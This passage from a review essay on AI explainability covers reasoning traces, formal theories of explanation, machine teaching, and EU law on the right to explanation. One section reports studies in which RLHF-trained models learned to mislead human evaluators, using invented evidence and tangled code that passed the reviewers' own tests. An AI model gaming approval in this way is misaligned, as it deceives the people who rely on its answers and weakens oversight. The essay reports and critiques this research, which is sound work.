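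These ratings measure perceived understanding. Bhambri and colleagues did not test whether readers could predict an answer or catch a mistake. Summaries of the R1 traces scored 4.55 for understanding, almost the same as the assembled traces, even though people disliked the R1 traces themselves. This is encouraging for Kim and Lee's approach of rewriting the reasoning afterwards. But a summary can leave out a false start, and a reader who rates the summary highly has no way of knowing that something is missing.

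*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), a fuller version of the study, shows that a trace may have little to do with the answer that follows it. One small model was trained on deliberately wrong traces paired with correct answers. When asked for the man's other employer, it cited a job at a Royal Air Force college in its trace, then correctly answered "History Museum of Armenia". Anyone who read the trace as the model's explanation of its answer would be misled. Across the test problems, correct traces led to correct answers only 28% of the time.

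A position paper by the same group, *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), cites similar results from mathematics and programming, where small models improved even when trained on traces full of wrong calculations. These results undermine the assumption that a person must be able to follow a trace for it to be useful. They come from small models that learned from examples, so they don't show that a large model's reasoning never contributes to its answers.

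### Approval without correctness

Training can reward the reader's approval instead of ignoring the reader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

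Thirty-five native English speakers read the stories and had three minutes per answer. They had experience in reading and question-answering, and most were teachers, writers, editors or students. Ten students who knew the programming language Python checked the programs. They had ten minutes and could run each program and write their own tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
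|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward specific to the task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from general user preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The arguments for wrong answers became more consistent and used more believable invented evidence. The wrong programs became harder to read, with fewer functions and more tangled control flow, so the students relied on their own tests. One wrong program passed every test its reader wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. Before training, the model had written a tidier program that passed 58.3% of the full set, and its error was easy to find.

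However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined Wen and colleagues' training code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model was never given the stories, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

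They repaired only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a tight limit on program length may itself have encouraged dense code.

Wen and colleagues' human measurements are still valid, but for the story questions they were taken on a model that could hardly gain reward except by being convincing. They are good evidence that such training can make wrong answers more persuasive, but poor evidence of how often ordinary training does so. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute the size of the effect.

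In the two story settings, 71% and 76% of readers made more errors after the model was trained, so roughly a quarter did not. Wen and colleagues did not study which readers resist the effect, and they suggest future work on readers of different ability.

They also rewarded the model for actual correctness. It then gave more correct answers, and its wrong ones misled people far less often. Together with the arithmetic experiment, this suggests that rewarding correctness removes the incentive to persuade without adding an incentive to be clear.

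### A proof that checkers accept and nobody yet understands

Mathematics is an extreme case because a program can check an argument completely. Lean is a language for writing proofs in enough detail for a computer to verify each step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis, conjectured in 1859, is about the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge published a four-page note and the source code, but no paper.

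The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later. Dozens of people had compiled the 17 million lines, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem exactly matched the Riemann hypothesis as experts had earlier stated it in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof. One took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

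This proof is about as complete and sound as a solution can be. Yet KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) reported on 22 November that nobody had understood it. The mathematicians quoted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) could say which fields it draws on. Terence Tao saw in it much of the Langlands programme, a large body of theory and conjecture that connects distant parts of mathematics, and Filippo Nuccio saw most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, expected that extracting the ideas would take years.

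Putting the proof into ordinary prose doesn't solve the problem. Formal proofs are usually longer than human ones, and the blog Computational Complexity (2026) calls the ratio of their lengths the "de Bruijn factor". But according to Torres, Alpöge's written versions were more than 250,000 pages long. The Lean proof has at most 68 lines for each of those pages, so the formal language accounts for little of the length.

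The example also shows a weakness in using a less capable verifier to stand in for a person. A Lean checker has no built-in number theory, so in that respect it is weaker than any mathematician, but it can follow millions of tiny steps without losing track. A small language model may have limits more like a reader's, but this has to be shown by experiment, and the arithmetic study showed it only for one kind of problem and 45 seconds of reading.

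In March, Computational Complexity asked whether its readers would be satisfied by a Lean proof they couldn't understand. Its example was a proof that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Such a proof might well satisfy someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but it wouldn't satisfy a researcher hoping to use the method elsewhere.

Publishing a readable proof next to the formal one can solve this problem only if the two correspond. OpenAI published both in September 2026 for a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, as Cook (2026) noted in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*. Torres reports that the mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared the two and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The checker's acceptance of the Lean proof therefore provides no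 assurance about the written argument. Kim and Lee's translator has the same problem, because it has to preserve the solver's answer but not its reasoning.

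## Can one explanation suit people who know different things?

A proof checker gives the same result whoever reads the proof, but what a reader gets from an explanation depends partly on what they already know. Researchers have formalised this for causal explanations, robots that explain their plans, and teachers who give one lesson to a whole class. They mostly assume that people all ask the same question and differ only in what they know or how they learn. They disagree on whether one explanation can suit everyone, largely because they make different assumptions about the downside of telling people things they don't need.

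### Explaining a fire to people who know half the story

*Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines an explanation as a fact that the recipient does not know for certain but that, if true, would be a cause of the event, whatever else the recipient is unsure about. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, a Mr Johansson has lung cancer. Someone who knows that he worked with asbestos for years needs to be told that asbestos causes lung cancer, while someone who already knows the danger of asbestos needs to be told where he worked. Similarly, the applicant who was refused a loan knows the file but not the model, while the developer knows the model but may never have seen the file.

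Halpern (2024), in *Mathematical Explanations*, uses a later version of the definition. It starts from the set K of situations that the recipient considers possible. Each situation specifies what causes what and which background facts hold. A set of facts X explains an event E relative to K if it meets four conditions:

- Sufficiency: in every situation in K, making X true would bring about E.
- Causation: in every situation in K where X and E are both true, at least one fact in X is a cause of E or part of a cause.
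- Minimality: no smaller set of facts taken from X is already sufficient and causal in this sense.
- Possibility: K contains at least one situation in which X and E are both true.

Halpern applies this to a forest so wet that a fire needs both lightning and a dropped match. There are four situations: neither happened, only the lightning, only the match, or both. Someone who knows nothing about that day considers all four possible. For this person, "lightning" is not a sufficient explanation, because one of the four situations has lightning but no match and no fire. "A match" is not sufficient either, for the same reason, so the explanation has to contain both.

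Someone who saw the lightning considers only two situations possible, lightning alone and lightning with a match. A match would bring about the fire in either situation, so the match is the whole explanation. "Lightning and a match" no longer qualifies because it breaks minimality, since part of it is enough to explain the fire. For someone who saw the match fall, the lightning is the explanation, and stating both facts breaks minimality too.

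| What the recipient knows | "Lightning" | "A match" | "Lightning and a match" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact | Not sufficient | Not sufficient | Explains the fire |
| The lightning | Not sufficient | Explains the fire | Not minimal |
| The match | Explains the fire | Not sufficient | Not minimal |

No column works for all three people, or even for the two who each know half. This result depends entirely on the minimality condition. Without it, "lightning and a match" would explain the fire to everybody, though two of the three would hear one fact they already knew. Under the definition, that is a failure regardless of how much the extra fact burdens the listener. Here the burden is probably tiny, but if a credit model uses hundreds of inputs, a list of everything that somebody might not know could be useless to everybody.

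In this example, anyone who knows that the fire needed both causes, saw the lightning and can see the forest burning can already work out that somebody dropped a match, so Halpern calls the match a trivial explanation for this person. Halpern and Pearl's original definition considers only situations in which the fire happened, so it gives this person no explanation at all. The example works if an unattended campfire could have started the fire by itself, because the person can then no longer infer the match.

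Minimality doesn't always remove facts the recipient already knows. Halpern asks why 4373 is the sum of two squares. By Fermat's two-squares theorem, an odd prime is the sum of two squares exactly when it leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4. For someone who knows this theorem, the explanation is that 4373 is prime and leaves a remainder of 1. The explanation includes the remainder, even though the recipient can see it at once, because primality alone would not be a cause. Someone who has never heard of the theorem would gain little from this explanation and might prefer to see that 62² + 23² = 4373.

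Halpern and Pearl also allow partial explanations, which they grade by the probability that the stated fact, given that it is true, really explains the event. In their example, Victoria has a tan after a holiday in the Canary Islands. If the recipient thinks there is a 90% chance that it was sunny during her holiday, "she was in the Canaries" scores 0.9 as an explanation of her tan. If the recipient puts the chance at 30%, it scores 0.3. So one sentence can be a fairly good explanation for many people without being a complete one for any of them.

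### Correcting a mistaken picture of a robot

Under Halpern's definition, the match cannot explain the fire to a person who is certain there was no match, because the possibility condition fails. Research on robot planning does deal with false beliefs. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a 2017 paper that introduced the approach, treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the recipient's picture of the robot. One of its examples is the Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arms and lower its torso before it moves. The person directing it may not know this and may wonder why it doesn't just drive off.

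Let C(π, M) be the cost of a plan π according to a model M. The robot's plan π* is the cheapest according to its own model, but may look wasteful or impossible according to the recipient's. The explanation changes the recipient's model into a new one, M̂, in which

C(π*, M̂) = min over π of C(π, M̂)

so that no other plan now looks better. An explanation that achieves this with the fewest corrections is called minimally complete. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) puts the same idea into logic, as a set of statements to add and a set of beliefs to remove. An applicant might know that the bank refuses anyone who has missed a payment, but believe that they never missed one. The explanation then has to add the missed payment and remove the false belief before the refusal follows.

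An explanation that makes the fewest corrections may stop being enough when the person learns something new. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on this approach, gives an example in which the person directing the Fetch robot has accepted its plan and then learns that the robot must crouch before moving. The plan no longer makes sense to them, because it contains no separate crouching step and they don't know that tucking in the arms also lowers the torso. A somewhat longer explanation would have mentioned this. The same thing could happen in an audience whose members learn different facts elsewhere.

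Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the approach on people in a study also titled *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In a mock search and rescue, a robot inside a damaged building had the current map and a human supervisor outside had an old one. Twenty-two participants first played the robot and marked corrections on the supervisor's map. The twelve who were not told to be brief mostly passed on every difference between the maps. The ten who had to use as little information as possible mostly gave minimally complete explanations.

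Another 27 participants played the supervisor and judged whether the robot's plans were optimal. They earned 50 points for a correct judgement and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. Those who asked for explanations then judged the great majority of the plans correctly. This is evidence of understanding, not just satisfaction, because the participants had to use the corrections to earn points.

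However, the program knew exactly which map each supervisor had. The study did not compare people who started from different maps of the same building, so it doesn't show whether one set of corrections would have suited them all. Even when participants had the right facts, they were not always confident about what followed from them. About a third of the time, they asked for an explanation of a plan that was already optimal on the map in front of them, which Chakraborti and colleagues attributed to the penalties for mistakes and the mental effort of checking a route.

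### One explanation for sixteen possible recipients

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* also covers cases where the explainer doesn't know exactly what the recipient believes. The same method can be used for an audience of several people, since an explanation that works for every set of beliefs one person might hold also works for a group whose members each hold one of those sets.

In one example, a rescue robot does not know what its commander believes about four things: whether each of two paths is clear, whether the robot can use its hands, and whether clearing rubble requires hands. Each belief could go either way, so the commander could have any of sixteen models of the situation. If the robot worked out a minimal explanation for each model separately, the explanations might be inconsistent with one another, so it searches for one set of corrections that makes its plan optimal in all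 sixteen. Three corrections are enough: the robot cannot use its hands, clearing rubble requires hands, and one of the paths is not clear.

The program constructs two models instead of checking every one. The most favourable model combines the beliefs that make the goal easiest to reach, and the least favourable combines those that make it hardest. If the plan works in the least favourable model and no better plan exists in the most favourable one, the plan is optimal in all the models between them.

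A common explanation of this kind always exists, because in the worst case the explainer can correct every difference. This doesn't contradict the fire example, because the planning method looks for the shortest explanation that works for the whole group, whereas Halpern's definition requires the explanation to be minimal for each person. By the planning standard, "lightning and a match" would be a good explanation for the three people in the forest.

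An explainer can also choose an explanation that works for only part of the audience. The book defines an explanation's robustness as the total probability of the recipient models for which it works. If those probabilities stand for shares of an audience, a robustness of 0.8 means the plan will still look wrong to one person in five. That may be acceptable if covering the last fifth would double the explanation's length.

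*Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018) applies similar reasoning to differences in expertise. It represents a less expert user's model as a simplified version of the planner's own, and searches for a minimal explanation when the planner doesn't know which simplification the user has in mind. This assumes that novices know less than the system but don't believe anything that conflicts with it, which is often false of loan applicants.

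### One lesson for a whole class

Machine teaching is the theory of how a teacher who already knows the answer should choose examples for a learner, usually an algorithm. *No Learner Left Behind* (Zhu, Liu and Lopes, 2017) studies what happens when different learners have to receive the same examples.

Suppose the lesson is that a line has slope 1. Each learner estimates the slope from examples but pulls its estimate towards zero, and a number λ sets how strongly. From a single example (x, y) it learns

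slope = xy / (x² + λ)

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) works through a case with two such learners. The example x = 1, y = 2 exaggerates the slope and teaches a learner with λ = 1 the correct value, 1. A learner with λ = 2 concludes from the same example that the slope is 2/3, and would need y = 3 to get it right. Adding more examples can't make both learners exactly right, because the sums of xy and x² are the same for both and different values of λ then produce different slopes.

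Shared examples can teach both learners nearly the right slope. If x can't exceed 1, the formula that Zhu, Liu and Lopes derive gives four shared examples to bring both within 0.1 of the correct slope, and 49 to bring them within 0.01. Taught separately, each would need one example to learn it exactly. In the cases they solve, the number of shared examples depends on how far apart the two most different learners are, not on how many learners there are. Teaching everyone separately isn't always the most efficient arrangement, because similar learners can share a lesson.

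If a lesson can't be perfect for everybody, someone has to decide whose shortfall matters. Zhu, Singla and colleagues give two objectives. Let R(λ, D) be the error that learner λ is left with after lesson D, f(λ) the share of learners of that type, and η the weight on the lesson's cost. The worst-case objective is

min over D of [ max over λ of R(λ, D) + η · cost(D) ]

and the average-case objective, for a finite number of types, is

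min over D of [ Σ f(λ) · R(λ, D) + η · cost(D) ]

In an invented example, a bank has three equally long explanations of its credit model and tests each on experts and novices. Each group's score is the share of test questions it answers correctly. Experts make up 70% of the audience.

| Explanation | Experts | Novices | Average | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.2 |
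| B | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.3 |
| A for experts, C for novices | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

If everyone gets the same explanation, A has the highest average score, but novices then get only one question in five right. B has the highest worst-case score, though it is not the best explanation for any group. Giving A to the experts and C to the novices scores 0.87.

With these scores, the compromise, B, never has the highest average on its own. A has the highest average if more than half the audience are experts, and C does if fewer than half are. At exactly half, all three explanations tie at 0.55. A reward trained on pooled ratings behaves in much the same way, since it favours whatever most raters prefer. The worst-case objective can give a small group too much weight because it doesn't account for group size. It would select B even if only one recipient in a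 thousand were a novice.

Separate explanations help only if the bank can tell experts from novices. Every expert who receives C by mistake scores 0.3 instead of 0.9, and every novice who receives A by mistake scores 0.2 instead of 0.8. If the bank misjudges a share e of each group, the average score falls to 0.87 − 0.6e. When e is 30%, separate explanations do no better on average than giving everyone A.

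### A longer lesson can reach everyone

The bank in this example had to choose between finished explanations. A teacher who can keep adding material has more options. *Iterative Classroom Teaching* (Yeo, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under certain conditions, one shared sequence of examples brings every learner as close to the target as the teacher wants.

Each of their N learners starts with a different guess about the target, which is a list of d numbers, and has its own learning rate η. At every step the whole class sees the same example x with its correct answer, and each learner adjusts its guess. Its remaining error changes as follows, where the dot between x and the old error is the dot product:

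new error = old error − η · x · (x · old error)

An example changes only the part of a learner's error that lies in the example's direction. If the teacher keeps the examples small enough for the fastest learner, no learner's error grows, so an example chosen for one learner at worst wastes a step for another. The teacher repeatedly picks the direction in which the class's errors, weighted by learning rate, are largest.

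The number of examples needed in a shared sequence grows in proportion to min(d, N) · log(1/ε), where d is the number of dimensions, N is the number of learners and ε is the accuracy the teacher wants. Teaching each learner separately takes a total that grows with N · log(1/ε). For one simulated class with 300 learners and 25 dimensions, the factor multiplying log(1/ε) is at most 25 for the shared sequence and 300 for separate teaching.

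A shared lesson saves work for the teacher, but each learner sees examples meant for others, and usually more examples overall than in an individual lesson. Yeo and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation about telling butterflies from moths, based on the mistakes of 67 crowd workers. The shared sequence began with a tiger moth, which helped learners who mistook tiger moths for butterflies, but those who mistook butterflies for moths would have gained more from a butterfly. Dividing the class by type of mistake required only a few more examples from the teacher and considerably reduced the work for each learner.

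The teacher in the main theorem knows each learner's learning rate and can see each learner's current guess at every step. Yeo and colleagues prove similar results for a teacher with slightly inaccurate information, but not for one who knows nothing about the class.

Lopes and Melo (2019), in *Class Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learners*, found a kind of task for which longer lessons don't help. Their learners watch a demonstration and infer what it is meant to achieve. For example, when adding two-digit numbers, a learner with a good memory does best to keep the carried digit in mind, while one with a poor memory does best to write it down. A single demonstration can't show both as the right next step. Lopes and Melo prove that learners can share a demonstration only if the same course of action is best for all of them, and that accepting small errors doesn't remove the problem.

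When different learners get the same demonstration, the loss in value depends on which learner the teacher designed it for. In a simulated tooth-brushing task, one of the two learners couldn't hold two objects at once. Giving both learners the demonstration that was best for one of them lost 4% of the achievable value on average, while giving them the one that was best for the other lost 50%.

Unlike these demonstrations, a written explanation can include conditional advice, such as "write the carried digit down if you tend to forget it". This works for people who can tell which case applies to them. A bank could do something similar by putting advice for applicants and notes for loan officers under separate headings.

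### From formal recipients to human readers

These results leave open whether one explanation can suit a mixed human audience. The negative results concern explanations that must be minimal for every recipient, teach every learner exactly, or show one action to people who need different ones. Ordinary explanations rarely have to meet these standards. A refused applicant can skip a sentence about something they already know, and may need only a roughly correct idea of how the model treats debt.

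These results also don't prove that a long enough explanation will reach everybody. In Yeo and colleagues' theorem, an unneeded example only takes up a learner's time. But a person may get confused, miss the one sentence that was new, or stop reading, and instruction that helps novices sometimes hinders experts. Adding material until everyone is covered may therefore leave some people worse off than a shorter text would have.

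The recipients in formal models also reason better than people do. Recipients in Halpern's definition immediately see what follows from what they know, so any fact they could infer counts as one they already know. Chakraborti and colleagues' participants evidently found inference harder. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* acknowledges that nobody can yet model human reasoning accurately enough to predict how much effort an explanation will require. Zhu, Liu and Lopes say that real students are more complex than the learners they model.

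The explainer usually has to know what the recipients believe, or at least the range of things they might believe. A bank knows an applicant's debts and payment history, but not whether the applicant thinks checking their own credit score lowers it.

Comparing the average with the worst case is the safest part to carry over, because it requires only each group's test scores for each explanation, not a theory of how people learn. A developer who records a single score for the whole audience can't make this comparison. With the invented scores above, that developer would choose explanation A without noticing that the novices had learned almost nothing from it.

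## Can one explanation suit people who want different things from it?

The three people in Halpern's burning forest example knew different things, but they all wanted to know why the forest burned. People who know the same facts can also need different explanations, because they may be asking different questions in the same words. The philosopher of science Bas van Fraassen showed how this happens in *The Scientific Image* (1980).

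### The three parts of a why-question

Van Fraassen treats a why-question as a combination of three things:

Q = ⟨P, X, R⟩

- P is the topic, the fact that someone wants explained.
- X is the contrast class, which contains P and the alternatives that the questioner has in mind.
- R is the relevance relation, which determines what sort of fact counts as an answer.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A". Someone who gives this answer claims that P is true, that the other members of X are false, and that A is true and relevant in the way R requires. A good answer also favours P over the other members of X.

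Relevance is the least obvious of the three. In van Fraassen's example, a father asks his son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. His answer is true, but the father wanted to hear something like "because we're expecting company".

Suppose a bank starts every application at 600 points. It subtracts 100 for each missed payment, 10 for each 1,000 euros of debt, and 30 for certain postcodes. A loan of 20,000 euros requires 400 points, and a loan of 5,000 euros requires 300. An applicant with two missed payments, 6,000 euros of debt and one of those postcodes asks for 20,000 euros. The applicant scores 310, so the bank refuses the loan.

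The applicant might ask, "Why me and not my neighbour?" The neighbour has the same postcode and the same debt but no missed payments, and so scored 510. The missed payments fully answer the question, because the postcode took 30 points off both scores. If the bank had refused the neighbour too, the applicant would be mistaken, and the bank should say so instead of answering the question.

The applicant might also ask, "Why did you refuse me and not offer a smaller loan?" This question is still about the refusal, but the missed payments don't answer it, since 310 points are enough for a loan of 5,000 euros. The bank didn't offer a smaller loan because its software checks only the amount requested, a fact that appears nowhere in the applicant's file.

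In the question "Why does the model use postcode?", the topic is a fact about the model, and the alternative is a model without postcodes. Two people can ask this question and still find different information relevant. A developer may want to know what in the training data gave postcodes their weight, while a regulator wants to know whether the bank has a lawful reason to use them. "Applicants from these postcodes defaulted more often" might satisfy the developer, but the regulator would learn little from it about whether the practice is lawful.

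A feature attribution is contrastive because it measures each feature against a baseline. If the baseline is a person with no missed payments, no debt and a neutral postcode, the applicant's chart shows −200 for missed payments, −60 for debt and −30 for postcode. If the baseline is the neighbour, it shows −200, 0 and 0. Both charts are faithful to the same formula, but an applicant who read the first as a comparison with the neighbour would wrongly blame the postcode.

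The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limits on the relevance relation. With a suitable choice of relation, any true statement can answer any why-question, so the position of the stars could explain the date of President Kennedy's death. A bank could treat whatever it likes to print in its refusal letters as relevant. Van Fraassen's analysis helps tell questions apart, but the choice of which ones deserve an answer needs a separate defence.

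### Which qualities matter for which use

In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked people which qualities an explanation should have for different uses. They took twelve qualities and six uses from the literature. Participants imagined someone carrying out a task with an AI application and rated the importance of each quality from 1 to 5.

Thirty-five XAI experts each considered one of five applications, such as loan approval or medical diagnosis. The other 32 participants were crowd workers with investing experience, who all considered an investment assistant. They first practised the definitions on a film recommender and had to get at least six of the twelve exercises right.

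The type of application made no significant difference to the experts' ratings, but the use did. The reported p-value was 0.038, although the test statistic printed beside it would imply a far smaller one. These are the two groups' combined averages for four of the qualities. Completeness means the explanation covers everything the system uses, or carries over to many of its recommendations, and stability means it stays consistent across similar cases.

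| Use | Faithfulness | Ease of understanding | Completeness | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing what the system can do | 4.10 | 4.24 | 3.45 | 4.06 |
| Making a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 | 3.34 | 3.88 |
| Adjusting how it works for oneself | 4.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 4.09 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 | 4.04 | 4.27 |
| Auditing the system | 4.66 | 3.60 | 4.28 | 3.97 |

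The importance of completeness varies most across uses, mattering a lot to an auditor and much less to someone deciding a single case. Only the experts rated the sixth use, improving the model, and they rated faithfulness and stability highest. For every use, participants also gave high ratings to explanations that describe their own limits and show how certain the system is, but few existing methods produce such explanations.

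Experts and crowd workers differed most clearly over personalisation. Experts rated it 2.94 for adjusting a system, while crowd workers rated it 4.09. The experts preferred explanations that answer follow-up questions. Liao and colleagues suggest that ordinary users may want the system to take the initiative, but warn that the two groups may have understood the terms differently.

Liao and colleagues also conclude that people would give up some faithfulness for an easier explanation when assessing a system. The ratings alone don't establish this, because participants rated each quality separately and never had to trade one for another. Ease of understanding also scored only 0.14 higher than faithfulness. One participant did write that leaving out some details might help newcomers, but a shorter explanation isn't necessarily less accurate. All the ratings are also opinions about imagined tasks,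 as the researchers acknowledge, and people may behave differently when making real decisions.

The study proposes using the ratings as weights. A developer would score a method on each quality, multiply each score by the quality's importance rating for the intended use, and add up the results. Suppose a full account scores 0.9 for completeness and 0.3 for ease of understanding, and a summary scores the reverse. On these two qualities alone, the summary scores higher for assessing a system (4.85 to 4.38), and the full account scores higher for auditing it (4.93 to 4.52).

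A weighted sum is a convenient way to compare methods, but it lets an explanation make up for being unfaithful by being easy to read. An invented story about low income could score higher than a truthful chart that is hard to read. A minimum score for faithfulness would prevent that.

### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

European law prioritises one purpose. When a phone operator refused the Austrian woman a ten-euro contract, she wanted to know how Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard her case, the score the company sent her indicated very good credit, although the profile behind the refusal classed her as not creditworthy.

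An expert appointed by that court thought she should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the intervals within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest a decision based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice reasoned that they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. It held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this need. The customer must be able to understand which of her data the company used, however complicated the calculation.

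They added that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. With one fewer missed payment, the invented loan applicant would have scored 410 and got the loan. This is very useful for contesting the data if one of the missed payments is an error in the records. It is less useful to an applicant who accepts the records but wants to contest the rule because she thinks the bank has no right to use postcodes, since it covers only missed payments.

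The Court of Justice also held that the company must explain any difference between the score it sent the customer and the profile that led to the refusal. In van Fraassen's terms, she can ask why the profile classed her as a bad risk rather than the good risk her score indicated.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a further right to an explanation, for decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of a high-risk system's output. As worded, it also applies when a loan officer reads a score and then decides. Under the text in SpringLex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes that the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring of individuals.

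It is unclear whether anyone can rely on this right yet. The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application*, and none of the listed exceptions covers Article 86. But lawmakers postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk, so a bank could argue that its model doesn't legally count as high-risk before then.

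The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, also exempts high-risk systems already in use when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. On that wording, a private bank could stay exempt from Article 86 for years if it doesn't significantly change the design of its credit model. The GDPR right doesn't depend on this timetable.

### One record with several answers

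*Explanation for Whom?*, a 2026 paper, proposes that explanations of important decisions should be "hospitable" to different questions. The argument has five steps:

1. A developer and a regulator can both read the same feature attribution carefully and still disagree about whether it explains anything.
2. Researchers judge explanations by qualities such as faithfulness, stability and sparsity (using few features). These describe how an explanation relates to the model, and reveal little about how it relates to the question someone came to ask.
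3. Whether an answer explains something depends on the question as well as on the answer. The older theory that explaining means deriving an event from laws ran into the same problem.
4. An important decision raises several legitimate questions.
5. Designers should therefore look neither for one better explanation nor for a separate one for each audience. They should keep one record in which each legitimate question has its own labelled answer, drawn from the same decision, and any divergence between the answers stays visible.

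The second step is mostly right, but faithfulness depends on the question more than it suggests. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that every measure of faithfulness assumes a reading of what the explanation claims, and that researchers have to justify that reading for the intended use. For example, a test that measured everything against the neighbour would mark the first loan score chart as wrong, although it is accurate for its own baseline.

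The last step doesn't follow from the others, since separate explanations could also answer each question. A shared record has the advantage that people can compare the answers. For a loan of 20,000 euros from the invented bank, the part about postcodes might read as follows.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Did the postcode lower this applicant's score? | Yes, by 30 points. |
| Would the applicant have got the loan with a neutral postcode? | No. The score would have been 340, and the loan requires 400. |
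| Would paying off all the debt be enough? | No. The score would be 370, and the postcode would then make the difference. |
| Does the postcode ever decide an application? | Yes, for people from these postcodes who score from 370 to 399. |

Every answer is correct. But a bank that wrote only to the applicant could truthfully report that the postcode made no difference to the outcome. The applicant might then pay off the debt and be surprised by a second refusal. Saying only that "postcode was a minor factor" would hide the same problem.

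The Austrian case shows what can happen without a shared record. The customer apparently received one assessment of her credit while the phone operator relied on another, and the difference was discovered only through a legal dispute.

### Separate explanations, or one complete account

The simplest alternative is to write a separate explanation for each role. *Interpretable to Whom?* identifies the roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system and examines how a person's role affects their goals, but it does not claim that one explanation per role is enough. Separate explanations are attractive because the applicant gets a short letter, the developer gets the technical detail, and the bank can keep trade secrets and other customers' data out of the letter.

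However, people in the same role can want different things. An applicant may want to complain today and apply again next year. A developer who has to answer a discrimination complaint needs to ask the same question as the regulator. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) therefore drops the usual sorting by role and describes what people know separately from what they need. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites interviews by Hoffman and colleagues, who found that stakeholder groups aren't always clearly distinct.

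Separate explanations would work better if the bank organised them by question. If it also drew them from the same data and let each person see the other explanations where confidentiality allows, the result would be very close to a hospitable record.

The opposite approach is to publish a complete technical account and let everyone derive what they need. The expert in the Austrian case came close to this position. It has some merit, because anyone who knows the invented bank's three deductions and two thresholds can work out every answer in the table about postcodes.

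But the formula doesn't contain everything people ask about. It doesn't include the reason for using postcodes or the fact that the software never considers a smaller loan. To answer the question about the neighbour, the bank would have to disclose the neighbour's payment history. A real credit model may also have millions of learned numbers, and a reader who could calculate with them would still have to choose a baseline. Most applicants can't do such calculations, so it makes little difference to them that the answers can be derived in principle.

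A complete account is still worth keeping for the people who check explanations. If the bank derives every answer from one stored version of the model and one set of inputs, two contradictory answers mean that somebody made a mistake, and an expert working for a court can find it. A hospitable record probably needs to be based on a complete account like this, with access to that account restricted.

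Someone also has to decide which questions are legitimate enough to go into the record. The law settles this for a few questions, such as which personal data the bank used. If the bank chooses the rest, it can leave out the question of whether postcodes ever decide an application and still give only true answers.

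## Do the usual quality scores predict what people understand?

Most researchers who develop explanation methods treat a better computed score for faithfulness or stability as a better explanation. They can compute these scores without showing the explanation to anyone, just as a bank could check that every answer in its record is true without asking applicants to read it. Few papers test whether people understand more when the scores improve.

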